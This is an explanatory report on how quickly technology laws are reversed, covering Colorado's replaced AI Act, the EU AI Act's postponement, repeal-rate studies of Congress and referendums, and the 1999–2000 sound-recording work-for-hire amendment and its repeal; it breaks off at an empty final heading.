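# Rapid reversals of technology legislation and what they imply for AI rules

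## What it means to reverse a law quickly

Governments sometimes reverse technology laws soon after making them. A reversal is rapid if a law or rule is undone, replaced, blocked or postponed within about three years of its adoption.

In November 1999 the US Congress added sound recordings to the kinds of commissioned work that a company can own from the start as a "work made for hire" if the artist agrees in writing. Eleven months later, the *Work Made For Hire and Copyright Corrections Act of 2000* reversed the change, retroactive to the day it was made.

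In May 2024 Colorado adopted a law on AI in decisions about jobs, housing, education and health care, the first in the country according to *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026), from the privacy group EPIC. In May 2026, weeks before the law's duties were due to take effect, the state replaced it with a narrower one.

The copyright amendment was in force for most of a year and was not replaced, while Colorado's act was replaced before it bound any company. Both count as quick reversals because the clock starts when a government adopts a law. If it started on the effective date (the day the duties begin to bind, often long after passage), it would never have started for Colorado. The three-year limit is a convention. It is long enough to include at least one congressional election and short enough to exclude the slow revision that older statutes go through.

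### Five routes

The most direct way to reverse a law is for the legislature that passed it to repeal it, with or without a replacement. The legislatures did this in both opening cases.

A new government can also undo its predecessor's executive actions. In April 1992 President George H. W. Bush ordered federal contractors to tell employees that they did not have to join a union, and Bill Clinton reversed the order in February 1993, soon after taking office.

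Courts can invalidate a law, or block it while they decide. A higher level of government can also override a lower one's law. Vermont passed a law in 2014 requiring labels on genetically modified food, and President Obama signed a federal law overriding it less than a month after the state law took effect (Fu and Phillips-Robins, 2025, *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?*). The mildest route is postponement, in which a later law moves the effective date but keeps the duties in place. The EU postponed its AI Act this way days before the Act's deadline in the summer of 2026.

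A single law can go through several of these steps. Colorado's legislature first delayed its AI Act, then a federal court blocked it, then the legislature replaced it. In such cases, this report classifies the reversal by the act that finally removed the old duties, here the replacement, and treats the earlier steps as background.

### Who can undo what

Legal instruments differ a good deal in how many people must agree to undo them. Executive orders require the fewest, followed by agency rules, state statutes, federal statutes, and EU regulations, with the last two close together.

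An executive order is a written directive from the US president. Richards (2021), in *Executive Orders*, describes how an order usually passes through the White House budget office and the Attorney General. This procedure is based on a 1962 executive order by President Kennedy, and there is no penalty for skipping it. The president who signed an order, or any later president, can revoke it without a vote.

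Executive orders are easy to revoke, but they can still last for years. The Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders and Presidential Transitions* (2024) traces the union notice through three reversals, in February 1993, February 2001 and January 2009. Only the first was rapid, since the next two overturned orders that had each stood for eight years. The procedure was easy throughout, but a change of party in the White House prompted each reversal, which came within weeks of the new president taking office.

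Agency rules take more work. A federal agency, using powers delegated by Congress, must publish a proposal, take public comments, answer the significant ones, and then generally wait at least 30 days after publishing the final text before the rule binds. Bowers and Sheffner (2021), in *Agency Rescissions of Legislative Rules*, explain that an agency generally has to repeat these steps to rescind a rule. If someone sues, the agency must also show a court "good reasons" for the change and deal with the interests of people who relied on the old rule. A new administration therefore cannot cancel a published rule on its first day, but it can pull back one that has not yet reached the Federal Register, the government's official journal.

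Congress can cancel recent agency rules faster under the Congressional Review Act of 1996, which requires only a simple majority in each chamber and the president's signature, and the Senate minority cannot filibuster. The law treats a canceled rule as if it had never taken effect, and the agency may not issue substantially the same rule again unless a later statute allows it. Congress has about 60 days of session to act, but for rules issued late in a session the window reopens in the next one. The Congressional Research Service's *The Congressional Review Act (CRA)* (2026) counts 43 rules overturned this way, 23 of them in 2025 and 2026. All 43 were overturned in four Congresses, each of which began with a new president replacing one from the other party.

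Passing or repealing a state statute takes the legislature's approval and the governor's signature, or enough votes to override a veto. Most state senates have no supermajority hurdle like the US Senate's, and a willing legislature can move very fast. The bill that replaced Colorado's AI Act went from introduction to signature in 13 days, passing the Senate 34–1 and the House 57–6, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). An agency could not rescind a contested rule nearly that fast. The ranking is based on how many separate bodies must consent, and it would look different if it were based on the time required.

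Repealing a federal statute takes a new bill, which both chambers of Congress must pass with the same text and the president must sign. If the president vetoes it, two-thirds of each chamber must vote to override. The Senate is usually the main obstacle. No Senate rule lets a bare majority end debate on most bills, and it usually takes three-fifths of senators to do so, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025). These requirements give existing federal law a good deal of protection from narrow majorities. But senators can waive their own rules by unanimous consent, so a repeal that nobody wants to fight can still go through in a few weeks.

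An EU regulation binds people and companies in all 27 member states directly, without a national law to carry it out. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes it. The European Parliament must then approve it by a majority, and the Council, where national ministers sit, must approve it by a qualified majority. According to the Council of the EU's *Qualified majority*, that takes at least 15 of the 27 states, together holding at least 65% of the population. An abstention counts as a vote against.

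Amending or repealing an EU regulation takes the same procedure as passing one, and normally has to start with a Commission proposal. The Council of the EU's *The ordinary legislative procedure* notes that the Parliament and the Council may ask for a proposal, but the Commission decides whether to make one. In principle, this adds a barrier that US federal statutes don't face. In practice, the three institutions can move quickly when they agree, and more than 85% of laws under this procedure pass at first reading or at the start of the second.

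The order changes when an outside body, rather than the one that made the law, undoes it. Courts can strike down any of the five. Congress can override agency rules, state statutes, and executive orders that rest on power it delegated. Only the courts and the Constitution stand above a federal statute. State statutes are the most vulnerable overall, because their own legislatures can repeal them easily and the federal government can displace them without the state's consent. This matters for AI rules because most American AI law is state law.

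### Dates, court orders and overrides

A law can exist for a long time without requiring anything of anyone. The EU distinguishes the date a law enters into force from its date of application, when it has legal effect, according to the Northern Ireland Assembly's *The EU law-making process* (2024). For instance, the 2026 amendment to the AI Act entered into force on July 27, 2026, and sets December 2, 2027 as the date many of the act's rules for high-risk systems begin to apply.

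An injunction is a court order that stops a government from enforcing a law, sometimes before the court has decided whether the law is valid. A temporary restraining order is the short-term emergency version. Scace (2026) reports in *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* that a federal court issued one against Colorado's original act on April 27, 2026. These orders do not change the text of the law, and if the state wins the case, the law's duties apply again.

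A severability clause keeps the valid parts of a law in force when a court strikes down another part. Congress included one in the copyright repeal of 2000, which applied retroactively to November 1999. The House Judiciary Committee explained in its report *Work Made for Hire and Copyright Corrections Act of 2000* (2000) that if a court found this retroactive effect unconstitutional for a particular person who had signed a contract between that date and the repeal, the clause would preserve the rest of the repeal.

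Preemption occurs when federal law displaces state law under the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, which gives federal law priority over conflicting state law. Congress can state in a statute that it preempts state law. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Preemption* (2023), courts can also infer preemption, for example when nobody could obey both laws at once.

A federal rule's effect on stricter state laws depends on whether it is a floor or a ceiling. Floor preemption sets a minimum and leaves stricter state laws standing. For example, states can set a minimum wage above the federal one. Ceiling preemption displaces the stricter laws too. In 1978 Congress barred states from making rules on airline "rates, routes, or services". According to ChangeLab Solutions' *Preemption*, business groups tend to favor ceilings because a floor makes them meet a minimum without capping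 what states can add. A bill described simply as "federal preemption" could be either, so readers need to see the clause itself to know whether stricter state laws would survive.

A sunset clause ends a law, or one section of it, on a set date unless the legislature renews it. For example, one provision of Colorado's replacement act requires the attorney general, until January 1, 2030, to give a company 60 days' notice before suing and, where a cure is possible, a chance to fix the violation. A law that expires on schedule has not been reversed, because its drafters chose the end date, but repealing a law years before that date would count as a reversal.

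### Four awkward cases

How fragile AI rules look depends heavily on what counts as a reversal. A definition limited to laws repealed without replacement would exclude both Colorado's act and the EU's, while one that included every failed proposal would produce an enormous list.

A law can be reversed only after it is enacted, so failed proposals are not reversals. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed SB 1047, a bill on extreme risks from advanced AI models, and in July 2025 the US Senate rejected a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. People often cite both as signs that AI legislation does not last, but they are evidence about how hard it is to pass a law, not how long a law survives once passed. The same opponents may block bills and push for repeals, but most bills die, and counting them would make the few cases where a government changed its mind hard to see.

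A law that nobody enforces is harder to classify, but it does not count as reversed. After the lawsuit against Colorado's original act, the state's attorney general, Phillip Weiser, confirmed that he would not enforce it that summer, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler. Such a promise may matter nearly as much as a repeal to a company deciding whether to hire compliance staff, but the duties remain law, and the official can reconsider or leave office. Laws can also fall into disuse on no particular date, and a count of rapid reversals needs dates. A court order blocking enforcement does count, because it binds the state regardless of what the attorney general prefers.

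Postponing a law counts as reversing it, though some would object. The EU's delay of its high-risk AI rules leaves people whom those rules would have protected in August 2026 without that protection until at least December 2027. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) does warn companies against reading the delay as a broad pause on regulation, and the same amendment added new prohibitions to the AI Act, including a ban on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material. Bowers and Sheffner cite American court decisions holding that suspending a published agency rule's effective date amounts to amending or repealing it, which is why an agency generally has to take public comments before delaying one. Postponement is still a separate category, because a delayed law keeps its full text and takes effect on a set date unless further legislation stops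 it.

Replacing a law with a narrower one counts as repeal and replacement, even when much of the subject matter survives. Labels are a poor guide because sources can describe the same bill differently. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) describes Colorado's old act as repealed, EPIC's headline describes it as amended, and the official summary describes a new act that "repeals and reenacts" the old provisions. A better test is to compare what a company had to do under each version. The 2024 act required developers to take reasonable care to protect people from discrimination by their systems, while the 2026 act centers on documentation, notices, and a right to ask for human review. A company that had built its compliance program around the 2024 act would have to rebuild much of it, so by this test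 the law was repealed and replaced.

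## How often laws are repealed, and when

Colorado's AI Act and the 1999 copyright amendment both ended quickly, but two examples cannot show how common that is. Political scientists and economists have tracked large groups of laws and recorded which ones legislatures later undid. Most of this work covers the US Congress, and most of it finds that laws are hard to remove.

### Hazard and survival

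The hazard rate is the chance that a legislature repeals a law during a given year, if the law was still in force when the year began. Call the hazard in the first year h1, in the second year h2, and so on. A law's chance of surviving its first t years is the product of its chances of getting through each one:

S(t) = (1 − h1)(1 − h2)...(1 − ht)

As an invented example, suppose the hazards in the first three years are 2%, 4% and 6%. Then S(3) = 0.98 × 0.96 × 0.94, or about 0.88, so 88 laws in 100 would still be in force after three years. If the hazard then stayed at 6% a year, only 57 would be left after ten years. Repeal would be fairly common over a decade, even though only 12 laws in 100 would be repealed in the first three years.

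Researchers estimate such rates with survival analysis, which epidemiologists use to study how long patients live with an illness. The method can include laws that are still in force when the data end. If the data stop in 2006, a law passed in 2004 counts as having lasted at least two years.

### Repeals in Congress

Jordan Ragusa, a political scientist at the College of Charleston, applied this method to major federal laws in a paper published in 2010. Ragusa traced each law on Yale political scientist David Mayhew's list of landmark laws from 1951 to 2006 in the legal database Westlaw and recorded every formal repeal of a provision. According to Ragusa's summary in LegBranch's *The Likelihood of “Repealing Health Care”*, the risk of repeal rose for about five Congresses, or ten years, and then fell for the rest of a law's life. Ragusa later reported in LegBranch's *Handicapping the GOP’s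 Prospects of Repealing Obamacare in the 114th Congress* (2015) that by forty years the risk was down to 4% per two-year Congress. That is about 2% a year.

These hazards include the repeal of even a single provision. Shortly before the 2010 midterm elections, Ragusa used the model to forecast the fate of the Affordable Care Act, the health insurance law that Congress had passed earlier that year. The forecast chance of some repeal was 52% in the next Congress if Republicans won only the House, and 69% in the following Congress if they won unified control of government in 2012. Ragusa guessed that the act had 1,300 provisions and attributed the high figures mainly to its size. Congress rarely repeals a whole law, and does so even less often now because modern laws are so complex.

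The hazard of repeal was 25% lower under divided government, when no one party holds the White House and both chambers, and 20% lower if the party that had enacted the law still controlled at least one chamber. These are proportional reductions, so a hazard of, say, 8% would fall by 25% to 6%. Polarization also lowered the hazard, since a repeal often needs votes from the other party to pass the Senate.

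Ragusa and Nathaniel Birkhead of Kansas State University then compiled a list of major repeals from old newspapers and reference books, because no government publication lists them. In *Parties, Preferences, and Congressional Organization* (2015), they counted 89 between 1877 and 2012, about 1.3 per Congress. The count gives a sense of scale, but it is not a hazard rate, which would also require the number of major laws that Congress could have repealed but did not.

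The 89 repeals come in bursts. Ragusa and Birkhead found in *Understanding when and why Congress repeals laws* (2015) that the bursts tend to come when the majority party is united and has recently returned from a long time in the minority, and that each condition strengthens the other's effect. When Republicans took both chambers in 1995, a one-standard-deviation rise in their unity would have increased the estimated probability of repeal by 208 percent, roughly tripling it. The probability could still be small after tripling, and 1995 was an extreme case. For a party that had controlled both chambers throughout the previous decade, greater unity made no difference. In *Undoing Past Policies*, Ragusa calls holding the House, the Senate and the White House at once only a weak predictor of repeal.

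Polarization protected laws in the 2010 study, while party unity endangers them in the later work. Both findings can hold because polarization is distance between the parties and unity is agreement within the majority. When a Congress has a lot of both, the majority is keen to repeal laws but finds few votes in the other party.

Ragusa's best examples from the years after 1995 are also old laws. Congress repealed Glass-Steagall, which had separated commercial from investment banking since the 1930s, and Aid to Families with Dependent Children, a welfare program of the same age. The same research finds that repeals are most likely within ten years of passage, but that describes the typical law. A party that regains a majority after a long time out of power has many old laws it wants to repeal, and it goes after those it has resented longest. Neither pattern suggests that repeal is most likely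 in a law's first three years, except perhaps for laws passed for a war, which Congress often repeals soon after the war ends. Tax laws are also among the most likely to be repealed.

Maltzman and Shipan (2008) studied changes short of repeal in *Change, Continuity, and the Evolution of the Law*, asking why Congress amends some significant laws soon after passage and leaves others alone. They found that laws written by diverse coalitions were less durable than laws written by strong, unified ones, and that later political conditions and court action also affected durability. Ragusa found that laws passed under divided government were harder to repeal, although the difference appeared only over a long period. These findings could both hold if compromise gives both parties a reason to keep a law but also to keep adjusting it.

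In *After Enactment* (2010), Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell studied federal programs rather than statutes. They tracked domestic programs created between 1971 and 2003 and found that a program's survival and size depended heavily on how much the party makeup of Congress differed from that of the Congress that created it. Programs were more likely to end when the difference was larger.

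### Why laws entrench

In 2017 Republicans controlled the White House and both chambers of Congress, but they still failed to repeal most of the Affordable Care Act, after more than fifty symbolic votes against it. In *Congress in Reverse* (2020), Ragusa and Birkhead use this failure to introduce the question of why some laws are repealed while others survive determined opposition.

Ragusa argues that repeal is difficult partly because it leaves little room for bargaining. Sponsors of a new law can adjust its terms and trade votes until they have a majority, but sponsors of a repeal have much less to offer because the choice is between the current law and whatever preceded it. Laws also gain defenders over time, which political scientists call entrenchment. Companies and citizens who benefit from a law will fight to keep it, and people tend to mind losing a benefit more than they enjoyed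 gaining it. Finally, the party that passed the law will usually resist repeal to protect its reputation, even if the law works badly. Ragusa and Birkhead sorted 60 years of congressional bills into new laws, reauthorizations, amendments, appropriations and repeals, and found that repeals were the least likely to pass either chamber, even after controlling for other features of the bills.

It is less clear why the risk rises before it falls. In 2015 Ragusa suggested that flaws emerge as agencies put a law into practice, so lawmakers come back to fix it. In the later essay Ragusa reports little evidence that problem-solving explains repeals and describes lawmakers' talk of bad legislation as cover for partisan aims. A ten-year peak would fit either account, since a decade is long enough for defects to appear and for the law's opponents to win a few elections.

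A new law can also have strong defenders. Around the start of 2025, Ragusa gave two laws from 2022 a good chance of surviving the new Congress: the CHIPS Act, which subsidizes semiconductor factories, and the Inflation Reduction Act, which subsidizes clean energy. Intel alone stood to receive an estimated $8.5 billion from CHIPS, and 18 House Republicans had signed a letter against ending the energy credits prematurely. Ragusa was only half right about the Inflation Reduction Act. In July 2025, less than three years after passing it, Congress ended many of its tax credits years early but left other parts in place.

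Some scholars think laws are less secure than the idea of entrenchment suggests. In *The Struggle to Remake Politics*, Patashnik and Zelizer argue that political scientists have paid too little attention to how fragile inherited commitments are. They cite the Affordable Care Act and the Dodd-Frank financial reforms, which both became law while their future was still contested.

### Close referendums

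Studies of Congress share a weakness. A law's survival does not show whether it lasted because legislators passed it or because the public wanted it so much that it would have come into force eventually anyway.

The economist Zach Freitas-Groff separated the effect of passing a law from the effect of its popularity by comparing referendums that narrowly passed with ones that narrowly failed. A measure that wins 50.5% of the vote has nearly the same public support as one that wins 49.5%, and small accidents such as the weather could have reversed the results, but only the first becomes law. If the narrow winners are much more often in force decades later than the narrow losers, passage itself must have made the difference. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design because it tests for a jump in outcomes at the threshold for passage.

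Freitas-Groff collected more than 800 state policies that came within 2.5 percentage points of the threshold for passing in referendums since 1900. Passing raised the chance that a policy was in force 20, 40 or 100 years later by over 40 percentage points, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Persistence in policy*. After a century, a little under 80% of the policies that narrowly passed were in force, compared with a little under 40% of those that narrowly failed. Freitas-Groff found similar persistence in smaller samples of congressional legislation and foreign referendums, and in existing data on state legislation.

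The losers' figure is well above zero because supporters try again. Gill, Lang and Pearson-Merkowitz (2023), in *The aftermath of ballot box success and failure*, used the same method on local votes about preserving land. Municipalities where a measure narrowly failed later held about 0.5 more referendums than those where it narrowly passed, and approved about 0.28 more, which means many of the losing sides got their way a few years late.

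Freitas-Groff explains persistence differently from Ragusa, and found no sign that policies build up their own supporters. The data better fit the explanation that attention drops after the vote, so few people try to reopen the question. Measures that affected more people directly, or drew more news coverage before the campaign, persisted less. If this explanation is right, a law that gets little attention is less likely to be repealed than a popular one that stays in the news.

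For comparisons, it matters that Freitas-Groff counts a policy as in force if some version of it is. A law that the legislature has cut back heavily can still count.

### The 1988 Medicare law

Congress quickly undid a major law, the Medicare Catastrophic Coverage Act of 1988, for reasons that don't fit Ragusa's conditions. The act expanded Medicare, the federal health program for older people, to protect them from ruinous medical bills. Beneficiaries were to pay for the expansion through higher premiums that rose with income. The House passed it 328–72 and the Senate 86–11, according to California Healthline, and President Reagan signed it that summer.

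The next year, after protests from older people, the House voted 360–66 to repeal the program, according to the Los Angeles Times' *House Acts on Protests by Elderly, Votes Repeal of Catastrophic Health Insurance*. Only 75 of the House's 435 seats did not vote for repeal, so at least 253 of the 328 seats that had backed the law must have changed sides. On November 21, 1989, in a dispute with the Senate over the terms, the House voted 352–63 to keep its position, according to Voteview's *101st Congress > House > Vote 365*. The repeal, the U.S. Congress' *Medicare Catastrophic Coverage Repeal Act of 1989* (1989), became law on December 13, about 17 months after the original. It restored the earlier Medicare provisions, but some parts of the 1988 law remained in force.

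Democrats controlled both chambers in 1988 and 1989, and a Republican was president in both years, so no new majority had come in seeking repeals. By Ragusa's 2010 estimates, divided government and the enacting party's continued control of Congress should both have lowered the risk of repeal, and the law was still far from its tenth year.

Cost helps explain the 1989 repeal of the Medicare Catastrophic Coverage Act. In July 1989 the Congressional Budget Office raised its estimate of the cost of the new drug coverage well above the figure Congress had seen when it passed the law, which was part of why members were considering repeal. Better-off beneficiaries were to pay much of the cost, and they knew it. California Healthline also cites pressure from industry. By Ragusa's account, repeals usually fail because they impose concentrated losses for a thinly spread gain. In 1989 the people facing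 concentrated losses favored repeal, and the new benefits were too recent to have won many defenders. The case also looks much more like lawmakers undoing a mistake than Ragusa's general finding would suggest.

### Famous fights are a poor sample

The attention a repeal campaign gets is a poor guide to whether it succeeds. *Intensity, Geography, and Time* (Mayhew and Yan, 2025) uses Ragusa and Birkhead's count of *New York Times* articles containing both "Congress" and "repeal", which has had five tall peaks since 1900. Two, in 1930 and 1932–33, concerned Prohibition, the national ban on alcohol, and one, in 1939, concerned the law on American neutrality. The other two were the failed attempts to repeal the Taft–Hartley Act, a 1947 labor law, in 1949 and the Affordable Care Act in 2017.

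Both of those last attempts failed. The states ratified Prohibition in 1919, and the campaign against it succeeded 14 years later, in 1933. So none of the three great domestic repeal campaigns got its target repealed within three years. Congress did repeal the 1988 Medicare law that quickly, but the newspaper count around 1989 had no peak half as high as the five. Mayhew and Yan also found several dozen other calls for repeal in the major parties' platforms since 1900, most of them now forgotten.

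Studying only laws that were reversed quickly can make angry, organized opposition look like a predictor of quick reversal, because nearly all of those laws faced it. The Affordable Care Act had such opponents for years without being repealed. Estimating how much a trigger matters also requires looking at laws that faced the same trigger and survived. A collection of rapid reversals leaves those laws out, so it can help explain how laws are reversed but not how often.

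### Applying the rates to AI laws

Someone might use these studies to argue that AI laws are fairly safe. The argument would run like this:

1. AI laws are enough like the laws in these studies for the same repeal rates to apply.
2. Governments mostly undo laws by formally repealing them.
3. The risk of repeal is low in the first few years and peaks about a decade after enactment.
4. Therefore most AI laws will get through their first three years intact.

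AI laws only loosely resemble the laws studied. Ragusa followed landmark federal statutes, while most American AI law is state law, which is easier to change. Freitas-Groff's evidence is closer to the AI case because it comes from the states and includes some ordinary legislation. Freitas-Groff found similar persistence across topics, which is reassuring, but had few observations on any one kind of policy. A collection that starts in 1900 is bound to offer little evidence about rules for a technology that changes every few months.

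Ragusa's figures cover only formal repeal, so they leave out court rulings, funding cuts, expired sunset clauses and executive action. They would miss the EU's postponement of its AI Act and the court order against Colorado's. Ragusa's method would count Colorado's replacement act as a repeal, since it removed provisions, but Freitas-Groff's might treat the narrower act as a surviving version of the old policy. These rates are therefore too low under the broader definition of a rapid reversal, and the studies give no way to tell by how much. Ragusa's figures are too high as a measure of how often entire laws are repealed, because they count the loss of a single provision.

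The timing of the risk may also be different for AI laws. Ragusa measures time from enactment, which is also when a law starts to become entrenched if it provides benefits soon afterward. But AI laws often take effect long after they are enacted. In the meantime, companies can already see what compliance will cost, and nobody has yet received any protection they could lose. The burden falls on a fairly small number of firms, while the benefit, such as a lower chance of unfair treatment by a hiring system, is spread over millions of people who may never notice it. This is close to the position of the 1988 Medicare law and far from that of the CHIPS Act, which Intel supported. Freitas-Groff's explanation is another reason for concern because it depends on people losing interest, and AI has stayed in the news. An obscure reporting duty might still benefit from neglect.

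Outright repeal within three years is uncommon for major laws, so a forecaster with no other information should expect that a given AI law will not be repealed that soon. The estimated chance of repeal should be higher if the law has yet to take effect, if its costs fall on organized companies, or if its legislature has already delayed it once, though no study here supports a figure for how much higher.

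The difficulty of repeal does little to protect a state AI law from Congress. A federal bill that displaces state rules is a new law, so its sponsors can trade votes and adjust its terms, which Ragusa says repeal sponsors usually cannot do. The change of control of Congress in January 2027 will affect who does that bargaining, but Ragusa's findings about new majorities concern the repeal of federal statutes and do not directly predict how the change will affect the states.

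## The 1999 change to musicians' copyright, repealed in 11 months

Congress seldom repeals its own laws within a year, but it did so with the copyright amendment of November 1999, and no member of either chamber spoke against the repeal on the floor. The four-word amendment mattered because of two older parts of copyright law: the rule on works made for hire, and authors' right to take back copyrights they have signed away.

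### Works made for hire

The law normally treats the person who creates a work as its author and first owner. For a work made for hire, it instead treats the employer, or the company that ordered the work, as the author from the start.

An employee's work is made for hire if it is part of the job. A freelancer's work is made for hire only if both sides sign a document saying so and the work is one of nine kinds listed in the Copyright Act of 1976. These are contributions to collective works, parts of films and other audiovisual works, translations, supplementary works such as forewords, compilations, instructional texts, tests, answer material for tests, and atlases. A contract can't add other kinds, so a freelance painter is still the author of a portrait even if the painter and the client sign a paper calling it a work made for hire.

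The list looks arbitrary because it came out of bargaining. According to *Sound Recordings as Works Made for Hire* (Peters, 2000), particular industries proposed each kind of work during the 1960s, and the negotiators argued over each proposal. The record industry never proposed recordings. Peters, then head of the US Copyright Office, suggested that the companies may have seen no need, because in the 1960s they owned the studios, employed the backup singers and engineers, and claimed featured artists as employees too. By the 1990s many artists were hiring their own producers and musicians, and in 1989 the Supreme Court had held that a group that commissioned a sculpture was not the sculptor's employer, partly because he used his own tools and studio. That made it much harder for a record company to call a singer an employee.

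The companies therefore relied on the list, arguing that an album is a collective work or a compilation and that each track is a contribution to it. Peters thought this might well be valid for albums but would be weaker if listeners began buying single songs online. Some performers' representatives replied that a set of songs by one artist, delivered by that artist, is not a collective work. In March 1999 a federal court in New Jersey held in *Ballas v. Tedesco* that recordings fit none of the nine kinds of work on the list (Rafoth, *Limitations of the 1999 Work-For-Hire Amendment*, 2000). A second federal court said much the same that year. Representative Howard Berman, the senior Democrat on the House copyright subcommittee, later pointed out that neither court had explained its reasoning in depth or dealt with the collective-work argument (House Judiciary Committee, *United States Copyright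 Office and Sound Recordings as Work Made for Hire*, 2000).

So by late 1999 the question was open, with a few rulings leaning toward the artists.

### The right to end a transfer

An author who was not working for hire can assign a copyright to a company, and a new recording artist usually has to. For assignments made since 1978, the Copyright Act lets the author end the assignment after 35 years and recover the rights, even if the contract was meant to last forever. Congress reasoned that nobody can know what a work is worth before it has been on the market, and that unknown authors have little bargaining power. *It's the End of the World as Musicians Know It* (Starshak, 2001) reports that the trio TLC declared bankruptcy in 1996, a year after releasing an album that sold ten million copies. After the record company's deductions, the three members had sixty cents per album to share.

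A singer who assigned a new recording to a record company on June 1, 1978, could take it back during the five years starting June 1, 2013. The law requires between two and ten years' notice, so the singer could have given notice as early as June 2003. If the singer missed the five-year window, the company would keep the recording for the rest of the copyright.

If the same recording was a work made for hire, the company was its author and the singer had no copyright to reclaim. The company's copyright would last until the end of 2073, 95 years after the recording's release, so work-for-hire status gave it about sixty more years of ownership.

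### Four words in a spending law

The 1999 amendment added "as a sound recording" to the list of commissioned works that can be works made for hire. Most recording contracts already called the recordings works made for hire and said that the artist assigned the rights if a court disagreed. Artists who assigned their rights could still reclaim them after 35 years. With recordings on the list, the work-for-hire clause would be valid without the assignment, and almost anyone with a standard contract would lose the right to reclaim.

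Rafoth argued that the change reached only recordings made after November 29, 1999, because courts presume that new statutes do not apply to the past. On that reading, no artist would have lost anything in practice until late 2034. But artists with older recordings also had reason to worry, because Congress had put the amendment under the heading "Technical Amendments", and the conference committee, the members of both chambers who settled the bill's final text, had described it as clarifying. A record company could cite both as evidence that recordings had always qualified as works made for hire, including those from 1978. Peters thought a court should give the label no weight, but performers' representatives were less sure.

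The request grew out of a bill against cybersquatting, which is registering other people's names as web addresses to sell them back. The bill had an exception for people who register a name in connection with a copyrighted work they own, including a work made for hire. Hilary Rosen, president of the Recording Industry Association of America (RIAA), the record companies' trade group, said this exception was the only reason for the amendment. Starshak found that the RIAA's general counsel had recommended a "clarifying amendment" on the same point in the early 1990s. Representative John Conyers, the senior Democrat on the full Judiciary Committee, said people had been trying to get the change for years, but Berman said nobody had asked him for it in his 18 years in Congress.

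Negotiators folded the cybersquatting bill into a satellite television bill, then put both into a 1,174-page year-end spending law. No committee held a hearing on the four words, which were in section 1011(d) of the part called the Intellectual Property and Communications Omnibus Reform Act.

Accounts of the conference's last days differ. Howard Coble, the Republican who chaired the copyright subcommittee, said that two staff members had raised the amendment openly days before the conference ended, and that no member or staffer had objected. Representative Rick Boucher, a Democrat on the subcommittee, told Stout, in *Work for Hire*, that a staff member had added it "literally in the dark of night". The amendment looked more suspicious when a subcommittee lawyer involved in it soon took a job as an RIAA lobbyist. Berman, who had no partisan reason to defend Coble's staff, denied any conspiracy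 or trade of favors, and several other Democrats on the subcommittee vouched for Coble.

On November 18 an official of the AFL-CIO, the national union federation, called Berman to object and faxed over a law firm's letter. Half an hour later the House adopted the package. President Clinton signed it on November 29.

### From *Billboard* to the hearing

Lobbyists for the American Federation of Television and Radio Artists had found the four words only after they appeared in the conference report, which members cannot amend. In January 2000 the trade magazine *Billboard* began publishing articles on the change, and the artists started to organize. Don Henley and Sheryl Crow founded the Recording Artists' Coalition, which had 44 performers by late July, including Billy Joel and Bruce Springsteen. They opposed a trade group that had spent just over $1 million on lobbying in 1999.

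Coble at first thought the artists were overreacting. The Copyright Office had registered recordings as works made for hire for years, so he thought the amendment simply wrote existing practice into law. Those registrations were weaker evidence than they seem, because the office does not check whether a recording meets the legal definition. When staff consulted Peters in 1999, she too thought the amendment would reflect industry practice, although she expected performers to dislike it.

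Coble agreed to a hearing, which took place on May 25, 2000. Berman told the subcommittee that he had changed his mind. He said both sides had read the old law reasonably, so an amendment that chose between their readings was not technical. Conyers, Boucher and two other members, Democrat Zoe Lofgren and Republican Mary Bono, called for restoring the old text. Coble doubted there was time to legislate before the session ended.

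Peters agreed that the change was substantive but told the subcommittee that it had "much merit". A recording may have a dozen or more co-authors, counting musicians and producers. If several sign one assignment together, a majority must agree to end it, but a producer or guitarist who signed separately can act alone. Each co-owner may license the whole recording without the others' consent if they share the profits. So if the guitarist takes back one share, the record company keeps its other shares but loses exclusivity, and a rival could sell the identical recording. Peters worried that this would make many recordings unmarketable and let one contributor hold a company hostage.

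She proposed a compromise in which recordings would stay on the list, but "key contributors" would keep the right to end a transfer. These would include featured performers such as Madonna, and perhaps some producers, but not background musicians.

The artists did not accept the offer. On June 14 seven organizations, including the two main performers' unions, met in New York and agreed to demand immediate repeal, according to Allegro's *Coalition Formed to Fight Copyright Act Changes* (2000). Their demand was simpler than Peters's and didn't require anyone to define a key contributor.

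### Repeal as though nothing had happened

The record companies were willing to give up the four words, but they feared that the deletion could leave them worse off than before 1999. Judges often look at what Congress has added and removed when they interpret a statute, so a judge could conclude that Congress had taken recordings off the list because it wanted them excluded.

The House Judiciary Committee cited a precedent for that fear in its report on the repeal. In *American Automobile Association v. United States* (1961), the automobile club wanted to spread its members' prepaid dues over the life of each membership for tax purposes. Congress had allowed that kind of accounting in 1954 and retroactively repealed the provision the next year. The Supreme Court counted that repeal against the club.

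The artists feared the opposite, that a judge would read the "technical" amendment of 1999 as proof that recordings had always qualified. Jay Cooper, the artists' lawyer, and Cary Sherman of the RIAA spent much of the summer on wording that would protect both sides. The talks nearly failed when the RIAA asked for language saying that recordings could be eligible, which Cooper's side refused. The two sides settled in August.

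The resulting act deletes the four words and adds an unusual paragraph to the Copyright Act's definitions. Under that paragraph, courts and the Copyright Office must interpret the list as if the 1999 amendment and its deletion "were never enacted". They may not treat either as a sign that Congress approved or disapproved of any earlier ruling. Because the repeal is retroactive, a recording made during the eleven months falls under the old rules.

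The bill became law 51 days after Coble introduced it on September 6, 2000, with sponsors from both parties. The House passed it on September 19, the Senate passed it by unanimous consent on October 12, and Clinton signed it on October 27. In the House debate (Congressional Record, 2000), Conyers said that Congress should not change property rules in the middle of the night without hearings. Coble still maintained that he had only meant the 1999 change to codify accepted practice.

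The instruction has puzzled some lawyers. In *Statutory Oddity*, a post on the blog The Volokh Conspiracy, a law professor asks whether Congress can order judges to ignore something that did happen. Congress often defines words in statutes, but here it told judges which evidence they could use to interpret a statute, and the professor thought this might intrude on their job. Legal scholars have argued both sides.

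### What the repeal left open

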